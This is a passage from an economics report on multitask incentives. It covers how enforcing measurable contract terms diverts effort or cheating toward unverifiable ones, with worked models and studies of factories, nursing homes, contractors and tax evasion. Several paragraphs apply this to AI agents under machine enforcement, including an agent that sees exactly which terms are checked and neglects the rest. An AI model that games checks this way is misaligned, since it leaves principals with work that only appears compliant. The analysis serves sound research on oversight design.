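The argument does not depend on the size of α, so a bonus of one dollar a day has the same effect as a bonus of a thousand. Measurement error is only an additional drawback of using α, so the result holds even when time is measured perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare the result to Farrell and Shapiro's finding that a clause fixing the price can be worse than having no contract, since it too reduces the incentive to supply quality.

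It is hard to believe that a one-dollar bonus could ruin a kitchen, and the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that an hour of work is the same to the builder whichever task it goes to. The second is that a builder on a fixed wage has no preference between the tasks and does as the homeowner asks. The residual motive in Proposition 1 is a liking for work in general. A builder who took some pride in good joinery in particular would ignore the dollar and carry on as before. The proposition is best read as the limiting case, with equation (7) covering performers whose tasks compete less strongly for their effort.

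If the homeowner had even a poor measure of quality, a contract could pay for both tasks. Holmstrom observes that if both tasks draw on a single pool of attention, the two rates would have to be equal, or the builder would again do only the better-paid task. He adds that both rates would have to be low because the quality measure is poor.

### One case in numbers

Suppose the cost of effort is

½(e₁² + e₂²) + γe₁e₂

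and the performer gets a satisfaction of s for each unit of e₂. Each unit of e₁ is worth b₁ to the beneficiary and each unit of e₂ is worth b₂. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Bonus Culture*, use this cost function and this kind of motive to study competition for talented employees. Their list of what the motive might contain goes beyond a wish to do the right thing and includes fear of stigma, concern for one's legacy and the risk of personal legal liability.

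Let b₁ = b₂ = 1, γ = 0.5 and s = 0.6, with a perfect check. These values are invented, and other values would give other answers. The performer's two stopping conditions are

e₁ + γe₂ = α and e₂ + γe₁ = s,

and solving them gives

e₁ = (α − γs)/(1 − γ²) and e₂ = (s − γα)/(1 − γ²)

as long as both come out positive. If one would come out negative, that effort is zero and the other condition alone fixes the rest. The joint surplus is the beneficiary's value plus the performer's satisfaction minus the cost of effort:

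e₁ + e₂ + 0.6e₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂²) − 0.5e₁e₂.

| Enforcement strength α | Effort on the verifiable term | Effort on the unverifiable term | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

A deadline bonus of up to α = 0.3 has no effect. Because the performer is already working on faithfulness, the marginal cost of punctuality starts at γs = 0.3, and a smaller reward doesn't cover it. Above 0.3, the performer starts to shift effort from faithfulness to punctuality. The surplus peaks at α = 0.5, the value of b₁ − γb₂ in equation (7). At 0.7 it is back to its level without enforcement, and beyond that it is lower. If one unit is $100, the parties share $78 with no deadline bonus, about $81 with the best one and $64 at full strength.

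For this cost function, Bénabou and Tirole derive the loss from using the wrong α. As long as both efforts are positive, it is

(α − α*)²/(2(1 − γ²)),

where α* is the best value. Full strength overshoots by 0.5, and 0.25/1.5 is about 0.17, the gap between 0.81 and 0.64. Since the overshoot enters as a square, small errors are cheap. The same overshoot costs more as γ approaches 1.

Before pay is counted, the beneficiary receives more at full-strength enforcement than with none, since e₁ + e₂ rises from 0.60 to 1.07. The surplus is still lower because the performer's cost of effort rises from 0.18 to 0.51 and its satisfaction from careful work falls from 0.36 to 0.08. A human translator would need about 0.61 more in total pay to be as well off as before, which exceeds the beneficiary's gain of 0.47.

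When the performer is an AI agent, it is less clear that the satisfaction should count. The agent's operator pays for the computing time and may get nothing from the agent's disposition to be careful. Without the satisfaction, the surplus is 0.42 with no enforcement and 0.56 at full strength, and it peaks at 0.59 when α is 0.8. Full strength is still higher than optimal, but it is now better than no enforcement. In this example, then, full enforcement is worse than none only if somebody values the care for its own sake.

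Noise lowers the best α further. If rσ₁² is 0.2, equation (7) gives 0.5/1.15, or about 0.43. Better checking justifies raising α from there towards 0.5, but not above it.

Better monitoring can also reduce the surplus even if the contract doesn't change. Suppose the contract pays 1 per unit of punctuality, but the firm detects only half of it, so α is 0.5, which happens to be optimal. If the firm then installs a timestamp that never fails, α rises to 1 and the surplus falls from 0.81 to 0.64. Halving the reward would restore the surplus, but the parties would have to recognize that the reward needs to change.

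Parties who understand this trade-off may still enforce the measured term too strongly. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, firms can't see which applicants are the most productive. A high bonus rate is worth more to productive people than to others, so competing firms try to attract them by raising their rate above b₁ − γb₂, which draws effort away from the unmeasured task. An employer with no competitors instead sets too low a rate for its less productive workers. If firms could see how productive each applicant was, they would all choose the right rate, and competition would affect only fixed pay.

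### Changing how the tasks compete

When γ = 0, the tasks don't interact, so the performer sets e₁ = α and e₂ = s, and faithfulness stays at 0.60 whatever the bonus. The best α is 1, which raises the surplus from 0.78 to 1.28. Holmstrom says in the lecture that when costs are separable, each task can have its own rate, and the perfectly measured task should have a full-strength incentive.

When γ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier. An AI agent that has to prove that every cross-reference in the translation points to an existing clause will have opened each of those clauses, and may then need less effort to check what they mean. At γ = −0.5, raising α from 0 to 1 raises e₁ from 0.40 to 1.73 and e₂ from 0.80 to 1.47. The best α is now 1.5, more than punctuality is worth, because raising α also increases faithfulness. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to schools, where the case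 for rewarding test results is stronger if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

When γ is near 1, the performer returns to the builder's all-or-nothing behaviour. At γ = 0.9 and s = 0.6, the performer ignores punctuality until α reaches 0.54 and has dropped faithfulness altogether by 0.67. A beneficiary with only a rough idea of the performer's costs could easily raise α from below this range to above it without knowing the range existed.

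### Changing the residual motive

We now return to γ = 0.5 and vary s. With s = 0, there is nothing to divert. The performer sets e₁ = α, the surplus is α − ½α², and the best α is 1. Someone who assumes every performer is indifferent to everything outside the contract will therefore conclude that enforcement should be as strong as the task is valuable, which is correct under that assumption.

| Residual motive s | Surplus with no enforcement | Surplus at α = 1 | Best α | Surplus at the best α |
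|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 1.13 |

When s is below 0.5, full-strength enforcement drives e₂ to zero and yields exactly ½. With no enforcement, the performer sets e₂ = s, which yields s + ½s². No enforcement therefore starts to yield more than full strength when s passes √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

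As s rises past about 0.37, the best α jumps from 1 to 0.5. Equation (7) excludes this situation by requiring positive effort on both tasks. When s is between 0.25 and 0.5, the surplus has two peaks as α varies. One is at α = 0.5, where the performer does some of each task, and the other is at α = 1, where the beneficiary gives up on faithfulness and buys as much punctuality as it is worth. The peak at α = 1 is the higher of the two until s reaches about 0.37. Two beneficiaries with slightly different opinions of the same translator could therefore reasonably offer it very different contracts.

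A beneficiary may have no idea whether s is 0 or 0.6. If it chooses α = 0.5 and s turns out to be 0, it loses 0.125 compared with the best it could have done. If it chooses α = 1 and s turns out to be 0.6, it loses about 0.17. These losses are similar, so in this example neither the cautious choice nor the strict one is clearly safer, and learning s is worth some expense.

### A required minimum instead of a reward

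Deadlines, spending caps and pass marks set a level that the performer must meet. In the model, such a requirement diverts exactly as much effort from other terms as a reward that produces the same e₁, even though it doesn't reward the performer for doing better than required.

The reason is in the performer's second stopping condition, which can be written

e₂ = s − γe₁.

The performer's effort on faithfulness, e₂ = 0.6 − 0.5e₁, does not depend directly on α. It depends on how much punctuality, e₁, the performer supplies, whatever causes it. Suppose the contract pays no bonus but requires e₁ to be at least 0.93, the amount that a full-strength reward would have produced. The performer supplies exactly 0.93 and sets e₂ at 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.93, which is 0.13 as before, and the surplus is again 0.64. A requirement of 0.27 would reproduce the best contract.

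A performer would gain about 0.61 by ignoring the 0.93 floor, so any penalty above that secures compliance if it is certain to be imposed, and making it a hundred times larger has no further effect. This holds only if the performer can control e₁ exactly. A translator who is unsure how long the work will take, and who faces a severe penalty for finishing after noon, will plan to finish well before then. That safety margin is additional e₁, and it reduces faithfulness at the same rate.

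Machine enforcement between AI agents mostly takes this form. The Airlock in the travel contract blocks a forbidden booking outright, which amounts to a penalty of unlimited size. By the argument above, however severe the block is, it would make the agency's agent search less only if compliance took effort, and for the travel contract's sums it takes almost none. Even a clause that required hours of proof search before each booking would divert no more effort than a bonus that drew the same hours.

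### Finding γ and s in an actual case

Equation (7) also contains the values of the two tasks, which determine whether a given amount of diversion is worth tolerating. The beneficiary usually has some idea of these values. But whether diversion happens, and how much, depends on γ and s, which are properties of the performer.

The line e₂ = s − γe₁ suggests that γ and s can be estimated by observing both efforts under two strengths of enforcement. The points (0.27, 0.47) and (0.93, 0.13) from the table above lie on a line with a slope of −0.5 and a vertical intercept of 0.6, so γ is 0.5 and s is 0.6. The model only requires e₂ to be unverifiable to whoever enforces the contract, so a researcher may still be able to measure it. For example, a researcher can pay a bilingual lawyer to check a hundred sample translations, even where no client would do so for a forty-dollar job.

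The slope is unlikely to be the same everywhere. A translator with a free afternoon can be both prompt and careful, and the tasks begin to compete only when the afternoon fills up. An AI agent with a fixed computing budget is like the translator with a full afternoon, and its γ could be close to 1. If the agent can use as much computing as it needs, or a separate program finds its proofs, γ could be close to zero. The beneficiary can sometimes change γ by dividing the tasks between performers, or free up effort by limiting outside work.

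The intercept s is how much the performer does on the unverifiable term when the verifiable term offers no reward and requires nothing. For people, a century of experience with piece rates, school tests and sales commissions gives some idea of how large s is and how much of it strong incentives displace. For an AI agent, s depends on training, and no one can assume that it is either large or zero.

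## Evidence from human work that effort moves to the measured task

In a real workplace, it is hard to compare weak and strong enforcement while holding everything else constant. If the employer can't see quality, an outsider usually can't either, and workers who learn that someone is recording quality have a reason to maintain it. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, addressed these problems by hiring secret inspectors.

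### Factory workers paid for quantity

Hong and colleagues ran nine sessions between 2009 and 2012 in five factories in Fujian, China. The 126 workers packed wall clocks and GPS attachments, assembled alarm devices, or wedged and wound small parts for clocks. The factories counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most one unit in twenty for quality and did not record who had made it, so workers faced almost no penalty for careless work. For the study, secret inspectors checked every unit and counted each worker's mistakes every hour.

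Each session began with a few hours of ordinary work as a baseline. A random half of the workers then got a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half got a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. In the next round, usually the next day, the groups swapped. In one session the target was 700 clock parts an hour, and each further part earned 0.2 yuan. Bonuses came to about 40 per cent of base pay.

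Some of the factories normally paid by the hour and others by the piece, and the two groups responded very differently. The defect rate in the table is the number of mistakes made divided by the number possible.

| Usual pay | Measure | Baseline | Thank-you letter | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage (64 workers) | Hours in which the worker reached the target | 7.9% | 51.1% | 87.1% |
| Hourly wage | Average defect rate | 1.90% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
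| Piece rate (62 workers) | Hours in which the worker reached the target | 14.6% | 23.2% | 30.5% |
| Piece rate | Average defect rate | 0.132% | 0.123% | 0.125% |

Hourly-paid workers produced 29 per cent more under the bonus than after the thank-you letter, and they made more mistakes. The same people worked under both letters, in random order, so the difference shows individual workers diverting effort from accuracy to output.

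The size of the increase in defects is less certain. Hong and colleagues report that the bonus raised the defect rate of hourly-paid workers by 97 per cent, a figure that comes from a regression on the logarithm of the rate. About a quarter of all worker-hours had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so they added one ten-millionth to every rate. An hour that goes from no defects to a rate of 1 per cent then raises the logarithm by 11.5, while a doubling from 1 to 2 per cent raises it by only 0.7. They found the same pattern with other small additions and with the plain defect rate, so the bonus does seem to have increased defects. The average rates are a better guide to the size of the increase, and they rose by about a third. For all 126 workers together, the difference between the average rates under the two letters falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

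The bonus may still have benefited the factory, even though it raised the rate of mistakes by about a third. Suppose each unit offers one chance of a mistake. After the thank-you letter, about 24 of every 1,000 units the hourly-paid workers made were faulty. On the bonus, they made about 1,310 units in the time they had taken to make 1,000, and about 41 were faulty. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the factory loses only if one fault costs it more than about 17 times the value of a unit. That is unlikely for a wall clock but could easily be true of an aircraft part. Hong and colleagues also found that output net of defects rose.

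The effect of the thank-you letter does not easily fit the simple model, in which e₂ = s − γe₁ and anything that raises quantity should lower quality. The letter raised the output of hourly-paid workers by about a fifth. Their defects did not increase in the regressions, and Hong and colleagues conclude that nothing in the work itself forced people to do it worse when they did it faster. However, the average defect rate rose from 1.90 to 2.37 per cent. The model could still fit the regression results if the letter also raised s, because a worker who feels noticed may try harder at everything.

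Workers on piece rates barely responded to the bonus. Their output rose by 3.7 per cent and their defect rate hardly moved. Hong and colleagues (2018) report that the trade-off is statistically significant only for hourly-paid workers. This fits their model's prediction for workers who, like those on piece rates, already have an incentive at the margin. In the 2015 version, they also speculate that piece-rate workers were already producing close to their maximum.

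Other reasons are possible. Three of the four piece-rate sessions took place in one factory and on one task, so the type of pay varied along with the job. Piece-rate workers also missed the target in most hours, and an extra unit below the target earned no bonus, so the scheme may hardly have raised α for them. Nor does their steady defect rate show that speed and care were compatible. Among hourly-paid workers, 1 per cent more output went with up to 2.2 per cent more defects. At that rate, a 3.7 per cent rise in output would have raised the piece-rate workers' defect rate from 0.123 to about 0.133 per cent, a change too small to detect with 62 people.

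### Studies in which quality held up

Most earlier studies had found a weak trade-off between quantity and quality, or none. Hong and colleagues attributed this to workers knowing that someone would see the quality of their work, even though nobody paid for it. In Lazear's study of windscreen fitters, the firm paid for each windscreen, but fitters had to replace defective ones at their own cost. Hossain and List had earlier paid workers for quantity in one of the same Fujian factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no loss of quality.

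Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment, much like a deadline bonus for a translator, in which Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to send in their reports on time. The reports arrived much sooner, and the recommendations to the editor, who knows which referee wrote them, were no worse. The reports to the papers' authors, who don't know, became slightly shorter. So the referees diverted a little effort, but only from the part of the work that readers couldn't trace to them.

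There is also contrary evidence from schools, although the teacher was one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's main examples. In the experiments from Kenya and India that Hong and colleagues cite, paying teachers for results raised students' performance on the rewarded measures without lowering it on the unrewarded ones.

In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) found in experiments that workers paid a piece rate for quantity produced higher-quality work than workers on a fixed wage. They explain this by what workers infer from the contract. Workers usually don't know how well an employer can monitor them. An employer who offers a piece rate must be able to count pieces, so workers may conclude that the employer is good at monitoring in general, including monitoring quality.

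A small addition to the model shows when such an inference outweighs diversion. Let m be the extra gain per unit of quality that the worker expects because the employer might be checking. The second stopping condition becomes e₂ + γe₁ = s + m, and effort on quality is

e₂ = (s + m − γα)/(1 − γ²).

In the earlier example, with γ = 0.5 and s = 0.6, a reward of α = 0.5 cut effort on quality from 0.60 to 0.47. If the same reward also leads the worker to suspect monitoring, and the suspicion is worth m = 0.1, effort on quality returns to 0.60. If the suspicion is stronger, the piece rate raises effort on quality above 0.60, even though the tasks compete for effort as much as before.

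On this account, the result doesn't conflict with the one from Fujian. The factory workers knew from experience how lightly their employers inspected, and most had met similar bonuses in busy seasons, so they learned nothing new about monitoring from the letter. It also follows that the benefit should fade as workers learn that nobody is checking quality. A performer that can read exactly which terms an enforcer checks, as the agency's agent can in the travel contract, has no reason to draw the inference. Precise machine enforcement may therefore remove a protection that vague human enforcement accidentally provides.

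In *For love or money?*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and Gneezy secretly measured every dimension of effort in a field experiment that included gifts to workers. Workers who returned a kindness put their effort into work the employer could see and did less of the work the employer couldn't see. When the gift was negative, they cut back on everything. Part of what looks like a residual motive may therefore be a wish to be seen reciprocating, which wouldn't protect a term that nobody observes.

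### A piece rate or a voluntary bonus

In a laboratory, experimenters can set how strongly the tasks compete for effort. Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, had students in Munich play employers and employees over ten rounds, with a new anonymous partner in each. The employee chose an effort from 1 to 10 for each of two tasks, and the employer earned 10 × e₁ × e₂ tokens. The employee's cost depended only on the total, e₁ + e₂, so the tasks were perfect substitutes, as they are for Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder. A total effort of 10 cost the employee 50 tokens however it was split, but it earned the employer 90 tokens when split 9 and 1, and 250 when split 5 and 5.

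The employer could see effort on both tasks, but a contract could refer only to effort on task one. Each employer chose between two contracts, both with a fixed wage. One added a piece rate on task one, and the other added an announced bonus that the employer was free not to pay. If everyone cared only about money, no employer would pay the bonus, no employee would work for it, and the piece rate would be the better choice.

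Employers chose the voluntary bonus contract in 267 of 330 offers. Under the piece rate, effort averaged 8.95 on task one and 2.75 on task two, and employees did the minimum on task two in 26 of the 56 accepted contracts. Under the bonus contract, employees split their effort almost evenly. Total effort was about the same, averaging 12.05 under the bonus contract and 11.70 under the piece rate. Employers earned an average of 237 tokens with the bonus contract and 67 with the piece rate, and employees also earned more with the bonus contract.

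A quarter of the employees on bonus contracts did the minimum on both tasks, while a third chose at least 9 on both. Working hard was a gamble, because the employer paid no bonus in 45 of the 175 cases where total effort was 10 or more. Fehr and Schmidt explain the pattern with a model in which about 40 per cent of people dislike unequal outcomes enough to pay to reduce them. Such an employer rewards full effort with a bonus of 425 tokens, so a selfish employee gains from full effort if they think the chance of meeting one is above about 35 per cent. Oddly, the model implies that selfish employees work while fair-minded ones shirk, because fair-minded employees would resent an unpaid bonus more. Fehr and Schmidt couldn't test this because they had no independent measure of who was fair-minded.

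The experiment is weaker evidence of diversion than it appears, because the contracts differ in two ways. The piece-rate contract adds a reward for task one and removes the possibility of a bonus for both tasks. Employers chose the contract themselves, and none offered a fixed wage without a piece rate or bonus. In a companion experiment with a single task, generous fixed wages alone produced very poor results. Effort on task two might therefore have been low even without a piece rate, leaving little effort to divert.

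The experiment shows that replacing discretion with enforcement has a drawback. It also shows that seeing neglect is not enough to prevent it. The employers on piece-rate contracts saw that task two was being neglected, but they had no later round with the same person and no bonus to withhold. The family in the travel contract is in the same position once the escrow pays out automatically.

### Nursing homes, easier clients and false reports

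Public reporting can enforce a term without a contract if customers act on what is reported. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, studied the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, which made American nursing homes disclose their scores on some measures of quality but not others. After disclosure, better published scores attracted more residents. Scores on the published measures improved, and scores on the unpublished ones got worse. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut inputs to quality, which suggests that they redirected care rather than spending less on it.

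Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* finds that nonprofit nursing homes responded to disclosure as strongly as other homes, with the same improvement on the disclosed measures and the same decline on the less disclosed ones. Nonprofit homes also received fewer citations for deficiencies, so they may well have had a stronger residual motive. In the model, though, a stronger motive doesn't make the trade-off any less steep.

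Lu studied whole organisations after a change of policy, without random assignment or secret inspectors, so published scores could have improved for two reasons other than a shift of effort. Nursing homes may have selected easier clients, for example by not admitting people who were likely to get bedsores. They may also have falsified their results, since a home that fills in its own assessments can record fewer sores than it finds.

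| Explanation | Published measure | Unpublished measure | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Care really improves | Care really worsens for the same kind of resident | An independent record of both |
| Selection of easier clients | The score improves without better care | The score can move either way as the mix of residents changes | Residents' condition on arrival |
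| Falsified measures | The score improves only on paper | The score has no particular reason to change | An independent record of the published outcome |

The decline in the unpublished scores is therefore the most informative of Lu's findings. Falsifying the published scores wouldn't lower the unpublished ones. Selection could, but only if the residents the homes preferred did worse on the unpublished measures. People at low risk of bedsores are probably healthier in other ways too, so selection should improve most of the unpublished scores. Diversion of effort seems the most likely explanation, though this evidence is less direct than a count of each worker's mistakes.

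Piece rates can also lower quality through selection, by attracting fast, careless applicants, even if no one changes how they work. The Fujian experiment rules this out because it compares the same workers under both letters. It also rules out falsification because the workers didn't know that anyone was recording their mistakes.

### Suppliers scored on 136 items

Acea, which supplies electricity and water in the Rome area, hires contractors to maintain its power grid and used to choose them on price alone. In 2007 its auditors began scoring the contractors' work on 136 items of safety and quality. A few months later Acea told the contractors that these scores would count in future auctions, with 75 per cent of the weight on price and 25 per cent on past performance. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) follows the audits until 2017.

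Before the announcement, contractors complied with 25 per cent of the audited items. Compliance passed 80 per cent before the first auction under the new rule and later settled at about 90 per cent. The contractors behaved strategically, since compliance rose more on the items with greater weight in the score. But it also rose on the other items, so the heavily weighted items did not crowd them out.

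The rival explanations don't fit this case well. The selection of better contractors can't explain a rise that came mostly before the new auctions began, and nearly all the active contractors improved in similar ways. Lenient or corrupt auditors could have produced good scores, but Acea rotated its auditors to limit that risk. Acea's blackouts also became rarer, shorter and more predictable compared with those of other utilities, which falsified audits could not have achieved.

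The blackouts are also partial evidence about the work that auditors didn't score, since the grid would probably have suffered if contractors had met the 136 items by neglecting the rest of the job. But blackouts have many causes, and some kinds of neglect take years to show. Acea's water service, which the reform did not cover, neither improved nor worsened, so the company doesn't seem to have improved one service at the other's expense.

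Acea did not pay more for the better work. Prices stayed fairly stable between the announcement and the first new auctions and then fell. Andreyanov and colleagues value the gains in that first period at €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year for safety and €6.6 million for fewer blackouts. Using a model of the bidding, they estimate that the switch cut the winning firm's profit by about 12 per cent, or €1,100 per auction, before counting what the firm had spent on compliance. The contractors objected strongly, and Acea eventually dropped the system.

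### Why the results differ

Both of the model's quantities differ between Fujian and Rome. Each extra clock part that a factory worker in Fujian makes in an hour leaves less time to check the last one, so γ is large. A contractor in Rome can hire a site supervisor, buy better equipment and accept a lower profit. A supervisor who insists on barriers around a trench will probably insist on helmets too, so many of the 136 items may have been cost complements.

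The model gives a rough idea of how weak the competition between the items must have been. Extend the earlier cost function to n items, with the same γ between every pair, and let every item carry some weight in the score. As long as the contractor works on all the items, stronger enforcement increases effort on a given item only if its weight exceeds

γn/(1 + (n − 1)γ)

times the average weight. With two items and γ = 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds of the average. With 136 items it is 99 per cent, so nearly every item of below-average weight would have lost effort. Even γ = 0.01 gives a threshold of 58 per cent. Compliance rose on all the items despite their unequal weights, so either the lightest items weighed nearly as much as the rest or the items hardly competed at all.

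The amount of unpaid effort at the start differed just as much. Hourly-paid workers in Fujian got about 98 per cent of their steps right with almost nobody checking, so an incentive could divert a good deal of their care. Acea's contractors began by complying with only 25 per cent of the safety and quality items, so they had little unpaid effort to divert. For Acea, the model predicts a large gain from enforcement and little diversion, which is roughly what Andreyanov and colleagues found.

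A null result can also mean that enforcement was too weak to change effort. Hong and colleagues cite Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, who found that paying American health plans for quality had no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded measures. If effort on the rewarded task didn't rise, the model gives no reason to expect effort on the other to fall, so the finding is compatible with any value of γ. The same applies to the piece-rate workers in Fujian, who missed their target in more than two-thirds of the hours when a bonus was on offer.

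## When closing one way to cheat sends cheating elsewhere

For a factory worker in Fujian, meeting a target took effort that could have gone into accuracy. Many machine checks only forbid something, so complying with them takes no such effort. The travel agency's agent, for example, spends no time on not sending the passport to a stranger. The effort model therefore explains little about these checks. They can still worsen compliance with an unverifiable term by shifting cheating to it, and how much cheating shifts depends on how the different ways of cheating interact.

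### A model of two breaches

Take again the translation agency that can bill for untranslated pages or pass off unreviewed text as reviewed. A page count catches only the first. Let d₁ be the amount of this open breach and d₂ the amount of the hidden one. In the following model, which is this report's own illustration and not a published result, the agency's gain from cheating is

d₁ + d₂ − ½(d₁² + d₂²) − κd₁d₂.

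Each breach brings in 1 per unit at first and less as the agency does more of it, because the easy opportunities run out and the risk grows. The last term describes how the breaches interact. If κ is positive, doing more of one makes the other less profitable. This could happen if the client tolerates a certain amount of poor value, whatever its cause, and then leaves.

For κ between −1 and 1, the agency increases each breach until one more unit would bring it nothing, which gives

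d₁ + κd₂ = 1 and d₂ + κd₁ = 1.

Both breaches then equal 1/(1 + κ). A page count that blocks the open breach sets d₁ to zero, and the second condition gives d₂ = 1. The hidden breach has risen by

1 − 1/(1 + κ) = κ/(1 + κ),

while the check has removed 1/(1 + κ) of the open breach. Dividing the rise by the amount removed gives exactly κ, so κ is the share of the blocked cheating that moves elsewhere. A fine that only reduces the open breach displaces the same share, because d₂ = 1 − κd₁ however the reduction comes about.

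Whether the client gains also depends on how harmful the two breaches are. Let a unit of the open breach do harm of 1 and a unit of the hidden breach do harm of h. The check changes total harm from (1 + h)/(1 + κ) to h, which is an improvement only if

κh < 1.

Each unit of open cheating removed saves the client 1 but adds κ units of hidden cheating, which cost h each. That cost could plausibly be well above 1, because a client can refuse to pay for padding spotted on an invoice but may discover a flaw in an unreviewed clause only in court.

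| κ | Each breach before the check | Hidden breach after the check | Share displaced | Values of h for which the check helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.00 | 1 | None, and the hidden breach halves | All |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | None | All |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 50% | Below 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1 | 80% | Below 1.25 |

When κ is zero, the two ways of cheating are independent. The agency was already doing as much hidden cheating as was profitable, and the page count gives it no reason to do more.

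When κ is negative, the hidden breach depends on the open one, so reducing the open breach also reduces the hidden one. For example, an importer who declares a false value may also bribe a customs officer to overlook it. If a check makes false values impossible, the importer no longer has a reason to bribe the officer, so the bribery stops even though nobody was checking for it.

The performer loses from the check whenever κ is below 1, because its gain falls from 1/(1 + κ) to ½. The beneficiary can lose too. With κ = 0.8 and h = 2, the agency's gain falls from 0.56 to 0.50, and the harm to the client rises from 1.67 to 2. Complaints from the people a check restrains are therefore poor evidence that the check does any good.

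An agency that dislikes cheating will cheat less. But if that dislike reduces the gain from each unit of either breach by the same amount, every quantity in the model shrinks by the same proportion, and the share displaced is still κ.

### Ecuadorian firms and their costs

Tax returns are a good place to measure κ because both ways of cheating are measured in dollars. A firm that pays tax on its profit can conceal revenue or invent costs, and a dollar of either harms the treasury equally, so h is 1.

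*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies what happened when Ecuador's tax authority began checking the revenue that firms reported. The authority had records from banks, customs and credit-card companies, as well as the purchases that firms' customers reported when they filed for value-added tax. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms whose reported revenue was lower than these records showed, asking them to amend their returns. The notices covered tax years that had already ended, so firms could change only what they reported about their sales and purchases, and their responses could not involve any diversion of work.

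The check detected the discrepancy but did not block it, and most firms did nothing. The share that filed an amended return was 19 per cent in the round for 2008, 11 per cent for 2009 and 16 per cent for 2010. Some emails never arrived, but the firms also had little to fear, since the law allowed prosecution for failing to amend only if an official had delivered the notice by hand.

In the two later rounds, the notices stated the authority's own figure. Firms that raised their reported revenue in those rounds added 93 cents for each dollar of discrepancy, and more than a third of amending firms matched the figure exactly. The 2008 notices mentioned a discrepancy but not its size, and firms that raised their revenue added only 36 cents per dollar. Many firms seem to have reported as much additional revenue as they thought the authority could prove.

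For each dollar of revenue the firms added, they also added 96 cents of costs. Most costs were hard to verify without a full audit, and the item firms changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs". Taken at face value, this means κ and κh are both 0.96, so the check helped by about 4 cents on the dollar. Carrillo and colleagues' alternative estimates of the cost increase range from 90 to 98 cents.

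Some of the added costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues found that firms sometimes leave out genuine costs, because auditors look at profit as a share of revenue, so a small firm attracts less attention than a large firm with the same profit. A firm forced to report more revenue might then have claimed costs it had previously left out. Honest mistakes could also produce the pattern if a firm had forgotten to report a whole part of its business.

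The evidence suggests that honest mistakes were not the main explanation. Among the notified firms, 28 per cent had originally reported no revenue, which is hard to do by accident. A firm that had forgotten part of its business should also have earned roughly its usual profit rate on that part, but across firms the correlation between the two rates was −0.01. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the new costs were probably fake. If others were genuine, 0.96 overstates how much cheating moved, though it still describes the effect on the tax base.

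We would expect a κ near 1 if the cheater cares only about a total. In Carrillo and colleagues' model, the firm decides how much profit to report and then chooses the revenue and costs that produce it. When the authority fixes the revenue, the firm can return to almost the same profit by changing the costs. Only the risk of an audit keeps it from reporting exactly the same profit, which would look less plausible on a larger revenue.

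If every firm in the two later rounds had accepted the authority's figure and changed nothing else, tax collection would have risen by $193 million. About $23 million of that would have come from the firms that amended their returns. The notices actually raised about $2 million, or $1,851 per amending firm, which is still a gain because emails cost little to send. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a government in this position might allow firms to deduct only the costs that are easy to verify. This would close the second way of cheating, but it would also tax some genuine costs.

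### Philippine importers and the export zones

Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studies a much less successful check. The Philippines paid foreign companies to inspect goods before they left their country of origin, to stop importers from declaring a false value or a lower tariff class. From late 1989 to early 1992 this applied only to goods from nine Asian countries or territories, so Yang uses imports from everywhere else as a comparison group.

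Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt from inspection at first, so smugglers split their goods into small batches or declared values just under the limit. The government cut the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November. Goods for export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers could import materials duty-free, were still exempt, and an importer could divert them from a zone into the domestic market.

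Relative to the comparison group, the share of imports arriving in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points, and the share going to the zones rose by 2.7. The share in shipments under $500 hardly changed. The three shares together rose by 1 point, with a standard error of 1.3, so Yang can't reject the hypothesis that total avoidance stayed the same.

Taken literally, these figures mean that $1.60 of imports moved to the zones for every dollar that left the small shipments. The estimates are imprecise and also consistent with a one-for-one shift, but a ratio above one is possible in principle. The κ model can't produce such a ratio, because when κ exceeds 1 the performer uses only one breach at a time and replaces it with an equal amount of the other.

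Yang's explanation is that methods of smuggling have fixed costs. Let T be the duty payable on all of an importer's goods and q the share of them that it smuggles. In a slightly simplified notation, its gain is

Tq − cq² − F,

where c describes how fast the risk and expense grow with the share smuggled, and F is the cost of setting up the method at all. The importer does best with q = T/2c and then gains T²/4c − F. Splitting shipments needs little preparation, but the packing and paperwork mount up and a customs officer may notice the identical parcels. Using a zone requires a firm there, or a friendly one, after which large quantities can pass with little inspection. The zone therefore has a higher F and a lower c.

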